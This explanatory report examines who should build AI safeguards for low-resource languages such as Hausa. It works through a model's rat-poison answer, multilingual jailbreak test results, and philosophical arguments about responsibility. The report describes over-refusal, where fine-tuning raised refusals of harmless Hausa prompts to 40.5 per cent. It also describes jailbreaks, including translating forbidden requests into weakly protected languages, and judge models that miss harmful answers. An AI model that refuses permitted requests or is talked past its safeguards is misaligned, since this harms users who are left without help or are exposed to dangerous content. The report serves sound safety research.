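# Who Builds AI Safeguards for Underserved Languages and Regions

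## What AI safeguards are and who is able to change them

An AI safeguard is any measure that prevents, blocks or detects harmful behaviour by an AI system. Most of the systems this report covers are large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and produce text in chat windows, phone apps and messaging services. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to decline certain requests. Other safeguards are added around the model, such as a filter that checks every answer or a nurse who reads answers before they go out. Any safeguard can fail, so developers and their customers use several together, which engineers call defence in depth.

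Most work on AI safeguards happens in English. Models acquire many languages from the general text they first train on, while the later safety training relies mainly on English examples, as Mustafa and Wu (2026) explain in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*. A model can therefore chat fluently in a language in which nobody has tested its safeguards. Four groups could help address this. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. Deployers (a term some statutes define precisely) provide a model to their own staff, clients or public. Governments can fund, test and regulate. Regional researchers are the universities, institutes, companies and volunteer networks that work in and on underserved languages.

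A hypothetical charity in northern Nigeria runs a health assistant in Hausa, one of West Africa's largest languages, on a foreign company's model. Services much like it exist. The nonprofits eHealth Africa and Jacaranda Health have set out to test a pregnancy text-message service with 25,000 mothers in Kano State, and TechCabal's *AISHA is teaching WhatsApp to speak Nigerian* describes a health assistant that holds spoken conversations in Hausa.

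The harmful answer comes from a real test of a small OpenAI model. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025) reports Hausa answers that treated *shinkafar bera*, a rat poison made of a form of aluminium phosphide, as food. One answer described it as a kind of locust and listed what 100 grams contain. Inuwa-Dutse was looking for faults in a single model, so the finding shows that such an answer can occur, but not how often. Suppose the charity's assistant gives this answer to a pregnant woman.

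### Closed and open-weight models

How the company released the model determines what anyone can do about that answer. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. If the model is closed, the company keeps the weights, and the charity sends questions to the company's computers and receives answers back. If the model is open-weight, the charity can download the weights, run the model on its own machines and modify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists arrangements in between. Some companies keep a closed model's weights but let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of examples. Open-weight release is also limited, because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code to themselves.

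A typical service has six layers of protection, and control over each one shifts with the form of release:

| Layer | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Only the developer can inspect or change it | The developer usually keeps it private; others can add text through further training |
| Safety fine-tuning | The developer controls it; customers can add to it only where the developer offers that service | Anyone with the skill and computing power can study it, strengthen it or strip it out |
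| Guard model (a filter) | The developer runs its own out of sight; the deployer can add another | Whoever runs the model chooses, tests and changes the guard, or runs none |
| Instructions and settings | The deployer writes them, within the developer's limits | The deployer writes them, with few limits |
| Human review | The deployer reviews its own service; the developer may watch for misuse across all customers | The deployer alone |
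| Complaint and repair | The deployer can patch its own service; only the developer can repair the model | The deployer or a regional team can repair its own copy; nobody can repair every copy |

### One harmful answer, layer by layer

A model learns what a word refers to from its training text, and Hausa text is scarce. According to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), African languages together supply less than 0.5 per cent of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text. Inuwa-Dutse blames the rat-poison answer mainly on limited safety training in Hausa. But the answer explained the poison as a locust, which suggests a problem earlier in training, where the text probably included too few sentences that used the name to mean a poison. Only the company could have fixed that in a closed model. If a model is open-weight,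 others can continue its training with their own text, though they soon run into the same scarcity. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a study of such continued training, had about 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Hausa, compared with 2.9 billion of Swahili.

Safety fine-tuning follows general training. People write or rate answers to risky requests, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers often judge the outcome by the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. This figure can be badly misleading in a weakly supported language, where a model may seem safe only because it works poorly. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, gave 500 harmful Hausa prompts to a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba and recorded a refusal rate of 100 per cent.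 A second AI model, which they used as a judge, rated the language of 96 per cent of those refusals as poor, and manual review showed that the model often failed to engage with the prompt at all.

The opposite fault is over-refusal, declining or blocking harmless requests. When Lemofouet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 3,000 human-corrected examples, the share of harmless Hausa prompts it declined rose from 9.6 to 40.5 per cent. Over-refusal also does harm in a health service, for example when a woman asks about bleeding and gets an apology instead of an answer.

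In the rat poison case, the model needed training to respond that it did not recognise the name. Better refusals would have done little, because the woman's question was innocent. The charity can do that training on a closed model only if the company offers fine-tuning, but the charity or a regional team can do it on an open-weight model with fairly modest resources. Lemofouet and colleagues, who work in Cameroon, Nigeria, Germany and Britain, used two graphics processors and the published weights.

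The next layer is a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe so that software can block the unsafe ones. Its usual mark is the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of harmful items that the guard catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If 100 out of 1,000 answers are harmful and a guard flags 80 answers, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.60 and its F1 score about 0.67. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from the readiness report, tested existing guards on prompts in ten African languages, including Hausa. About half the prompts were harmful by design, so random guessing would have scored around 50 per cent. Nearly half of the guards scored 53.1 per cent or less.

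A guard that interprets *shinkafar bera* no better than the main model would let the answer through. But the charity can place a guard around a closed model as easily as around an open-weight one, because a guard works only with the questions and answers. If a regional team has trained that guard, local knowledge reaches users even if the foreign company changes nothing.

The charity's easiest fix is to change its own instructions, the text it places before every conversation. It could list the local names of household poisons and tell the model to refer any question about an unfamiliar substance to a nurse. This takes an afternoon and works on either kind of model. However, it covers only the dangers somebody thought to list, and a model may not always follow its instructions.

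A human reviewer can recognise a dangerous answer without a list. Inuwa-Dutse asked 61 people about the rat poison and an insecticide that the model had also recommended; 98 per cent identified the products as toxic, and the rest did not know them. Almost any Hausa-speaking nurse would have stopped the answer, but a reviewer reading an English translation might have seen only a harmless note about edible locusts. People cannot check every message in a chat service with millions of users, though in a pilot with 25,000 mothers, nurses could at least read the riskier answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns of automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to trust a system more than it deserves.

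After the answer has gone out, somebody has to notice the error and find a person who will act on it. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an article from South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the United Nations Development Programme, cites work by the nonprofit Ushahidi reporting that communities that speak low-resource languages often have no part in decisions about how to report and correct AI failures. The charity can add the missing name to its list the same day, but its ability to repair the model depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. If the model is closed, the charity has to wait for the company behind it, which can send a fix to every user at once if it decides that an error involving a Hausa word for rat poison is worth fixing. If the model is open-weight, the charity can repair its own copy, but this protects only its own users,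 and other services may keep running the faulty version for years.

Regional researchers and the government control none of these layers when the model is closed, but they could still have stopped the answer indirectly. A university in Kano could have included the poison's name in a public test for the company to run before release, or built the guard. Nigeria's government could have paid for the test or required one before the service opened.

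### What "low-resource" means

Estimates of the number of Hausa speakers range from about 94 million to more than 200 million, yet researchers class the language as low-resource. Mustafa and Wu distinguish three shortages that this term covers. Data scarcity is a lack of digital text to train on. Evaluation scarcity is a lack of tests, especially safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with scoring rules. Institutional scarcity is a lack of research organisations and of people with the time and training to write and label examples.

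Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, but researchers commonly call it low-resource because it has little digital text. Yet Mustafa and Wu place it with Arabic and Indonesian among the languages best supplied with tests written by native speakers, and they connect such tests with dedicated institutional investment. The number of people who speak a language therefore predicts neither how much text it has nor how well supplied it is with tests. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) traces the mismatch to historical differences in who had computers early, who could pay for research, and whose language had official backing. Peppin and colleagues work at the AI company Cohere and its research arm, Cohere Labs. Institutions can also collapse. Cohere Labs' Aya project had 35 motivated Burmese volunteers until civil war in Myanmar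 halted their contributions.

Hausa is in a middling position. The readiness report by Azime and colleagues rates it "fully ready" for inclusion in safety benchmarks, based on its available text, the quality of machine translation into it, its number of speakers and the existence of a national AI policy where people speak it. The rating means that a Hausa benchmark is worth building, but it does not measure whether a Hausa health service is safe. The policy criterion is also generous. The report counts 12 of Africa's 54 countries as having a national AI policy, including Nigeria but not Niger, where Hausa is the official language.

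Song and colleagues write that systematic safety testing is still not possible in most low-resource languages, because models handle them too poorly for the test prompts to work. A charity would struggle to find out whether this is true of its own language, because developers do not routinely list the languages a model supports, as Peppin and colleagues point out, let alone those in which they have checked its safeguards.

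### Language gaps and context gaps

Peppin and colleagues use "language gap" for the whole shortfall in performance and safety outside a few dominant languages. A narrower meaning is more useful for working out who can fix a fault. In this sense, a language gap exists when safeguards cover a harm in English but miss it in another language. In the rat poison case, for example, any sensible set of rules forbids presenting poison as food, but the safeguards missed the poison's Hausa name.

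In a context gap, the imported rules do not cover the harm at all. If the assistant tells a woman who is bleeding heavily to call an ambulance and wait, that advice is sound in London but could kill her in a village that no ambulance serves. It would be just as dangerous in perfect Hausa, and it would still pass a test translated from English.

Azime and colleagues built *AfriGuard* partly to close gaps of this second kind. They argue that existing benchmarks may under-represent local ethnic tensions, political grievances, community conflicts and poor access to healthcare. They based their harm categories on an English benchmark, company policies and advice from two specialists in African AI governance. Choosing categories locally also carries risks. Lemofouet and colleagues dropped four categories from the English dataset they adapted because they considered these specific to the West or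 of little local importance. One of the four was privacy violation, which a charity that keeps records of women's pregnancies would want to include.

Researchers can try to tell a language gap from a context gap by testing the same harm in two forms. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) did this with literal and culturally localised prompts in Hausa and three other languages. Fixing each gap takes different people. A frontier developer can narrow a language gap with more text, translated tests and checks by native speakers. It can't close a context gap until someone who lives there, in Kano for example, explains what the harm is.

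### Sovereign AI, localization and the kinds of evidence

Some governments would rather not depend on a foreign developer for AI safeguards. Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control some part of the AI it relies on, whether chips, data, models or operation. This effort can include localization, which means adapting an existing model to a country's language, law and norms instead of training a new one. Governments choose localization largely because it is cheaper, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A government that localizes an open-weight model gains control of every layer from safety fine-tuning onwards, but it still inherits whatever the original training data contained or lacked.

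Several kinds of evidence address different questions about who protects people like the charity's users. An argument about responsibility can give reasons why a developer owes Hausa speakers protection, and a statute can make that duty law, but neither shows that anyone has complied. A company's published policy records what the company promises and sometimes which languages it tested. Controlled tests give the same model matched prompts in several languages, and experiments with guard models measure what a new filter catches. Both produce firm numbers under laboratory conditions, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict risk in real use. Reports from running services are closer to real use, but the organisation in charge often writes them, as eHealth Africa does for the Kano pilot. Reviews that count who wrote and paid for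 safety tests can establish who has acted, but not whether the tests made any user safer.

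## Arguments about who should be responsible

If the woman who asked about *shinkafar bera* falls ill, several parties will have contributed. A foreign company trained the model on very little Hausa. The charity gave that model to pregnant women. The government did not ask for a test, and no university had written one. Political philosophers have long worked on harms like this, where many parties contribute and each one's share is hard to measure. They mostly write about poverty, climate change and clothing factories, so their theories need some adapting before they apply to AI.

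### Miller's connections

A common mistake is to give the duty to everybody. *Global Justice and Climate Change* (Miller, 2008) points out that if the duty to prevent warming falls on "human beings collectively", each person can pass it to someone else. Writers on multilingual AI sometimes make this mistake too. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak et al., 2026) makes several concrete proposals for testing AI in more languages, but ends by saying that "we need everyone on board".

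Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, had already suggested a way to narrow down "everyone" in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001). He looks for connections between a person in trouble and the parties who might help. A party may have caused the trouble, deserve blame for it, be especially able to fix it, or belong to the same community as the victim. Miller later added a party that benefits from the trouble without having caused it.

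None of these connections always outranks the others. Collins's *Distributing States' Duties* adapts Miller's example of an injured mountaineer. If the injury is serious, the strongest climber should help him down, because he may need carrying. If it is slight, his closest friend should help. If a teammate caused the fall, perhaps she should help. If she is also strong and his sister, the three reasons add up.

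In the Hausa case, the reasons for assigning responsibility conflict. The company has the most money and control, while the charity's nurses share a language with the woman and can reach her today. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory can let a state that caused suffering escape the duty to remedy it, and that no international body would enforce the duty anyway. The company could escape its duty in the same way if the nurses always deal with the problems it causes because they are closer.

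The people who must act in an emergency need not be the people who bear the cost. In an example from Collins, five teenagers are carrying a bookcase downstairs when one of them, Tim, who is chatting instead of watching his feet, drops it on a child. All five should immediately lift it off, as hard as each can, but Tim should pay the medical bill.

When a duty has several grounds, Collins would divide the cost among the grounds by weight, then divide each portion among the parties that ground applies to. Suppose a Hausa safety test costs $90,000 and fault counts twice as much as capacity, so $60,000 is assigned to fault and $30,000 to capacity. If the company and the charity were equally at fault, and only the company has money to spare, each pays $30,000 for fault and the company pays another $30,000 for capacity. Collins designed the rule for members of a single group, such as citizens of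 a state. Collins also accepts that people can put rough numbers on the weights only some of the time, and a company and a charity would probably disagree about those numbers for years.

In *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, Iwaki (2024) calls a related difficulty the disentanglement problem: nobody can work out how much each party contributed to a complex system. One answer is to ignore contributions and ask only who is able to help. This is simpler, but capacity is partly a choice. A company that hires no Hausa speakers is less able to fix Hausa errors, and it would be odd if that reduced its duty to fix them.

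### Young's social connection model

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005; full version 2006), Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, uses dangerous clothing factories to examine who is responsible for harm. She describes the usual approach as a liability model, which looks for an identifiable party whose voluntary action caused the harm. She still applies this model to managers who hire thugs to beat workers. But the American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and nobody can trace one shopper's purchase to one worker's injury.

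For such cases, Young proposes a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it. Finding one party guilty does not excuse the rest. The aim is mainly to prevent future harm, which the parties can do only by acting together. Young also asks people to question conditions they normally take for granted. In AI, one such condition is releasing a model to speakers of a hundred languages after safety training mostly in English.

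Responsibility can be shared unequally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* lists four considerations that Young offers for deciding who should do more: power to change the process, privilege within it, interest in changing it, and an existing ability to act as a group. A frontier developer has the most power and privilege. The mothers in Kano have the greatest interest, and Young thinks victims share responsibility, partly because they have information that others lack. However, their duty may lapse if fulfilling it would require extraordinary sacrifice.

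A review essay, *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, defends the liability model against Young's criticism. It argues that blaming one party need not excuse another, since two people who each light a fire big enough to burn down a house are both liable. It also objects that Young never defines "contribute". It adds that blame can be useful, as when campaigners got shoppers to care about factory conditions partly by blaming Nike.

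The defence of liability seems right for much of the Hausa case. The company can be at fault for skipping a test and the charity for skipping a check, and neither failure excuses the other. But liability gives little reason to hold the university in Kano responsible, since it did nothing wrong, even though it could do a great deal of good. Young's model includes the university only if it "contributes" to the problem, so it matters that she does not define the term. Miller's model includes it more easily, because it counts capacity and community as grounds for responsibility.

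### The case for frontier developers

1. A party that profits from a risky product and controls the means of making it safer should make it safer.
2. Frontier developers profit from users in many languages, and only they can change the weights of a closed model.
3. Frontier developers should therefore make their models safe in those languages.

In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) accept a similar conclusion. They use "socio-technical guardrails" to mean safety measures that change both how developers train a model and who decides what counts as harm. They want companies to publish, for every language, how often attacks on the model succeed and how often it refuses harmless requests.

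Lucas and colleagues also give a technical reason for making developers responsible. During safety training, a program called a reward model scores the main model's answers. They report that in low-resource languages, reward models pick the better answer 49 to 50 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. More safety training of the same kind would then achieve little, so they want developers to build safety in earlier, during general training, which hardly anyone else can do.

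Their own figures leave the cause of the gap between languages uncertain. Before safety training, Meta's LLaMA-2 gave harmful answers at similar rates in well-resourced and low-resource languages, 77.4 and 80.4 per cent. Afterwards, the rates were 35.6 and 57.0 per cent. A gap that opens during safety training could come from too little general text, as they think, or from too few safety examples in the languages concerned. They acknowledge that the key numbers come mainly from one 2024 study and need replication.

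Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, are more hopeful about late repairs. They describe a method that finds the parts of a model most responsible for harmful answers in a given language and adjusts only those, about 3 per cent of the model's parameters. It improved safety in all ten languages tested, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The method needs access to the weights, so it reduces dependence on developers only for open-weight models.

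A more basic objection is that control of the weights is useless without knowledge of the danger. An engineer in California who has never heard of *shinkafar bera* cannot train a model to recognise it. Philosophers have had a similar debate about past greenhouse gas emissions. Critics of the "polluter pays" principle say that countries did not know about the harm before about 1990, and others reply that one can owe a remedy without deserving blame. AI companies have a weaker excuse, because they know that their models answer in languages they have barely tested, and they can hire people who know the local dangers. The objection does show that the developer should not write the list of dangers alone.

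### The case for deployers

1. Whoever puts a product into a setting where it could injure people should check that it is safe there.
2. The deployer chooses the setting, the users and the task.
3. The deployer should therefore check the product in that setting, and hold it back if it fails.

The company may not know that a charity in Kano uses its model to advise pregnant women, while the charity knows that many of these women live far from a hospital. Bhatia and colleagues give a similar example from India, where a health test translated from English may omit the questions Indian patients ask about tuberculosis.

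Many deployers are like Young's small factory owners, who are barely solvent and work under contracts that larger firms dictate. A charity cannot inspect a closed model or the company's filter, and it may have two programmers and no one who has ever designed a safety test. On this view, premise 1 requires something that the charity cannot do.

A deployer that lacks staff can still decline to launch, or launch something smaller. A service that sends clinic times and passes every other question to a nurse needs much less testing. A lack of staff therefore limits what a deployer must build, but does not justify running a service it cannot check. However, if the charity closes its assistant, some women will get no advice at all, which may be worse than advice with occasional errors. Nobody can weigh the two without knowing how often the errors occur.

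Competition makes it harder for deployers to take responsibility, because one that pays for Hausa testers may lose its contract to one that doesn't. Young describes the usual remedy for factories, a legal minimum that every employer must meet, so that decent employers don't have to fear being undersold. Some jurisdictions now have statutes that place duties on deployers, but a legal minimum for Hausa works only if a usable Hausa test exists.

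### Why nobody builds the filter

Such a test or filter is close to what economists call a public good. One service can use it without leaving less for others, and once the builder publishes it, nobody can stop others from using it for free.

Suppose a good Hausa guard model costs $200,000 and would be worth $15,000 to each of 20 health services. Together they would gain $300,000, so somebody should build it. But a service that builds it alone loses $185,000, while the other 19 benefit and pay nothing. Each service does best by waiting for another to build the model, so it never gets built.

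The builder could keep the guard private and charge for it, but at $15,000 each, 14 of the 20 services would have to buy it before the builder recovered its costs. The poorest services would drop out first, and they may well serve the women with the fewest alternatives. The cost also doesn't fall for smaller languages, because a safety test needs roughly as many examples for a language with 100,000 speakers as for one with 100 million. Hausa has plenty of speakers, so its difficulty is mainly how little they can pay, but a language whose speakers are both few and poor would also have fewer people to share the cost.

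There is a precedent in medicine, where drug companies have historically spent about 90 per cent of their research money on about 10 per cent of diseases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has proposed a Health Impact Fund that would pay companies according to how much disease their drugs cure. A similar fund could pay for reductions in harmful AI answers in Hausa, but it would need a reliable way to count those answers, which Hausa lacks.

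A frontier developer is partly an exception. If thousands of Hausa services run on its model, one repair helps all of them, and the developer collects fees from each, though the total may be tiny. Peppin and colleagues include weak economic incentives among the reasons so many languages lack data, and Lucas and colleagues expect companies to keep underinvesting in smaller languages unless multilingual safety becomes a core requirement.

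Developers have one self-interested reason to act. Anyone can translate a forbidden English request into a weakly protected language and translate the answer back, so a gap in Hausa safeguards endangers English speakers too. This gives developers a reason to make their models refuse bomb instructions in Hausa, but not to teach them the local name of a rat poison.

### The case for governments

1. If people need a public good and no private party will supply enough of it, the government should pay for it.
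2. Safety tests and filters for underserved languages are such a good.
3. Only governments can force companies to disclose and test.
4. Governments should therefore fund these safeguards and require their use.

Peppin and colleagues want governments to pay for open safety tests, long-term work by human annotators and computing time for researchers. Lucas and colleagues want regulators to make companies report safety results for each language. Miller's work on climate supports giving states a central role. He would first divide the costs among states, then let each state divide its share among its citizens. He argues that no agency could enforce a separate target for every person on earth, and that nations should decide such matters for themselves, ideally through democratic debate.

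A government that pays for a filter may also want to decide what it blocks, and may count criticism of the president as a harm. Lucas and colleagues, citing a 2023 report by the advocacy group Freedom House, write that at least 22 countries require platforms to use automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech. Those rules apply to social media, not chat assistants, but a filter that can recognise political insults in Hausa could be used for either. A government and its opponents may also disagree completely about which answers in Arabic are harmful.

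Lucas and colleagues would respond by limiting what any authority may define. Universal rules would cover only harms such as child sexual abuse material and weapons instructions, and the affected communities would define the rest. Publishing the rate of wrongful refusals would expose a filter that blocks legitimate speech. That safeguard is reasonable only where people can publish such figures safely. Elsewhere, the objection stands, and outside funders have good reason to give the government no role in defining harms, even if it contributes money.

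Some governments also lack the means to enforce rules on companies. Young notes that poor states compete for investment and often cannot pay for inspectors. If a country makes up a tiny part of a company's market, the company may withdraw rather than comply.

### The case for regional researchers

1. Nobody can write a test for a danger that they don't recognise.
2. People who live and work in a language recognise dangers that outsiders miss.
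3. Regional researchers should therefore help to define harms, write tests and label examples.

The rat poison is good evidence for premise 2, since nearly everyone Inuwa-Dutse asked knew what it was. Banerjee and colleagues go further and want local communities to reduce harm as well as define it. They call on researchers in poorer countries to test models locally, collect local judgements about good and bad answers, and adjust models with methods that need few resources. They also want checks on every correction a company makes. In one study they summarise, factual corrections made in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A company could therefore repair an error in English and announce the repair while the error remained for most of the people affected.

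When a model is closed, this local work produces only a report, which the company may ignore. Bhatia and colleagues write that technology companies consult outside experts only sporadically and often as an afterthought. Even companies that give researchers access to their models can choose which researchers get it.

If the company does listen, another objection is that people in Kano have done a rich company's work without pay. Peppin and colleagues recall that during Cohere Labs' Aya project, power cuts ended some volunteers' online meetings early, and the organisers could not deliver thank-you gifts to contributors in Somalia, Yemen and Palestine. Cohere Labs released Aya's models and data publicly, so the volunteers' communities could use the results, but volunteers who improve a closed commercial model have no assurance that their communities will be able to use it.

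Young claims that victims share responsibility, but adds that they often need material aid from people with more power. She also cites research showing that employer-sponsored factory inspections were often ineffective or harmful when inspectors did not meaningfully involve workers. Leaving local people out is therefore not a solution. Lucas and colleagues recommend benefit-sharing agreements and tiered consent, which would let a community allow research on its data while forbidding commercial use. They point to Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data. Communities may also refuse to take part.

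Premise 2 is weaker than it looks in one respect, because "the community" needs the same scrutiny as Miller's "we". A computer scientist in Kano may know the poison's name without knowing what a village midwife hears from her patients. Local researchers may also belong to a group that looks down on its neighbours.

### Paying, building, defining and answering

Responsibility for a safeguard includes at least four duties: paying for it, building it, defining the harm it should prevent, and answering to the people affected when it fails. Much of the disagreement among these four arguments comes from treating those duties as one. Each argument supports some of the duties well and others poorly.

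People in Kano should have the main responsibility for defining the harm. Nurses, mothers and poison specialists could list the household products that people mistake for food, and the symptoms that require a hospital visit. The company can add what it knows about misuse elsewhere, but it has no special knowledge of Hausa names for pesticides.

A university team could then build the test and the guard model, but if the main model is closed, only the company can repair it. Neither the team nor the company needs to pay for all of its own work. The company has the strongest duty to pay for testing its own product because it earns money from that product. The case for government or donor money is stronger for a public guard model that protects users of every company's models. Whoever pays should have no veto over the list of harms, because a veto would let the funder decide what counts as a harm.

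The charity should answer to the woman first, because she asked its service and trusted it. It should tell her about the error, help her get treatment and suspend the faulty feature. The company should answer for its part in the error, especially if someone had reported it and the company did nothing. The university should answer for mistakes in its test, but holding its research team liable for a service the team does not run would be unfair.

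Splitting the duties among four parties also carries a risk, because each can blame the other three. Collins also warns of moral hazard. If Tim's friends will always help pay for his accidents, he has less reason to be careful on the stairs. Similarly, a company has less reason to prevent errors if Hausa volunteers fix them for free. A workable split would need a written agreement stating who does what, by when, and who pays if they don't.

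No experiment can settle whether profit creates a duty. But each argument also relies on facts, and those are open to test:

| Argument | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers should act | Safeguards are weaker outside English, and developers can fix this at a bearable cost | Equal protection across languages, or repairs that fail even with ample money and local advice |
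| Deployers should act | Deployers can find serious local errors before launch using the access they have | Errors that appear only after launch, or that deployers find and cannot correct |
| Governments should act | Private parties leave useful safeguards unbuilt, and public programmes supply them without suppressing legitimate speech | Adequate private supply, or public filters that mainly block criticism |
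| Regional researchers should act | Local knowledge catches harms that translated tests miss, and someone puts the results to use | Translated tests that work equally well, or local tests that nobody adopts |
| Several parties should divide the work | Payers, builders and local experts can cooperate while it stays clear who answers for failure | Joint projects in which funders control the definitions or nobody handles complaints |

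## Tests of the same models across languages

The case for making frontier developers responsible depends on their safeguards working less well outside English. Controlled tests check this by counting a model's unsafe answers to the same harmful requests in several languages. The requests change a little in translation, because a translator can easily soften a threat or lose a slang word. Some studies control for this much better than others.

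*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first multilingual safety benchmark, in *All Languages Matter* (2023), covered ten languages. It also reports that other studies from 2023 and 2024 found the models of that time several times as likely to give harmful answers in low-resource languages.

### The joint exercise led by Singapore

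*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Singapore's AI safety institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran with its counterparts in Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The English set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and breaches of intellectual property. People and translation software produced more than 6,000 further prompts in the other nine languages, and native speakers checked them.

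A third model judged each answer acceptable or unacceptable. Human graders at the institutes then judged the same answers, and their judgments overrode the model's where the two differed.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. English generally scored a little better than the other languages, which all came within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. Kiswahili (Swahili) trailed English, but so did well-resourced languages such as Japanese and Mandarin. On privacy, however, the best of the other languages beat English by about 8 points on one model and 14 on the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a single category, so a Kenyan deployer could gain a lot by testing both before choosing one.

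| Language | Result compared with English | How often judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| French | About 1 point apart on average; 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks, 6 to 8 points better on private information | 8.3% |
| Japanese | Jailbreaks succeeded 63.7% of the time, against 26.3% in English, on one model; 33% against 23% on the other | 18.9% |
| Korean | Where the answers to a jailbreak differed, 98 attempts succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English | 6.7% |
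| Mandarin | Worse overall; three kinds of jailbreak succeeded more than half the time | 10.6% |
| Cantonese | Unsafe answers about equally common; no jailbreaks in the test | 5% or less |
| Farsi | 21 of 496 answers were acceptable in English but not in Farsi; no jailbreaks in the test | 8.9% |
| Telugu | Inconsistent; one model answered in English more than 75% of the time | 15.0% |
| Kiswahili | About half of the answers to jailbreaks were acceptable on at least one model | 5% or less |
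| Malay | Weaker, often because the model gave a warning and then answered anyway | 5% or less |

These rows are not a ranking of the languages. Jailbreaks were the hardest category in almost every language, so Cantonese and Farsi look better partly because their tests left out jailbreaks. Farsi and Telugu also had only one grader each, and each language's results come from a single run.

Some of the differences would not appear in a count of unsafe answers. When a prompt defended keeping girls out of school, the English answer condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only gently. The graders had to accept both. Some Telugu answers were so nonsensical that graders could mark them harmless, much like the small Alibaba model's refusals in Hausa. The Canadian team that graded Telugu thought the safest reply to most of its prompts would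 have been that the model did not understand the language, but the models hardly ever gave that reply.

### Where the model judge failed

Using one AI model to grade another is cheap, and many multilingual studies depend on it, but the judge can miss many unacceptable answers. In the Japanese tests, people found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the judge caught only 41 of them. People found 30 of the other model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the judge caught 11. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so its errors all lowered the measured failure rate. A tester who relied on it would have put the first model's failure rate at about 10 per cent instead of 20.

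The judge most often went wrong on answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one Telugu case, it accepted step-by-step instructions because a short passage on ethics followed them. The Farsi graders found that it missed refusals unless they came at the start of an answer. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, possibly because a blunt "no" is impolite. The judge also rejected a Farsi ballad about a man with an Afghan name who defended his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted the English version, whose hero was called Caleb. The 8.3 per cent figure for French overstates the problem, because people and the judge agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. They disagreed more often about whether it counted as a refusal.

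Human graders have faults too. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly over several answers, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The Japanese team notes that graders could see the judge's verdict while grading. This probably made them more likely to agree with it, in which case the true disagreement is larger than the table shows.

### Four West African languages

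*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model from Google, in Hausa, which was not among Singapore's ten languages, and in Yoruba, Igbo and Igala. The model refused about 90 per cent of harmful requests in English, 55 per cent in Yoruba, 50 per cent in Igbo, 40 per cent in Hausa and 35 per cent in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers.

These are alarming figures, but they come from only 14 requests per language. Each request is worth about 7 percentage points, so the difference between Hausa and Igala could be a single answer. Faruna also defines a measure of how much refusal a language loses:

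Loss = 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English)

For Hausa, the formula gives 1 − (40 ÷ 90), or 0.56. The paper reports 0.50, which is 90 per cent minus 40 per cent, and its other three scores also match subtraction.

A more serious weakness is that the requests differed in framing as well as language. The English requests were blunt, while the others presented the same aim as history, fiction or local custom. Faruna argues that language matters more than framing, but does not give a separate refusal rate for framed English requests, which would settle the question. The scoring also favoured English. A program looked for English phrases such as "I cannot" and treated answers under 20 words as likely refusals, so it would have counted a long, polite refusal in Hausa as compliance.

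Both problems probably make the gap look bigger than it is. The failures are still real, since Faruna documents a harmful answer in each of the four languages and the plain English requests produced nothing similar. Measuring how common they are would take a few hundred matched requests, with the same framing used in English, and graders who speak the languages.

### What happens inside the model

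Oppong and colleagues studied open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, in Hausa, Amharic, Swahili and Twi, a language of Ghana. Because models write these languages so unreliably, the researchers decided against using a model as a judge and mainly measured what happens inside a model as it reads a prompt.

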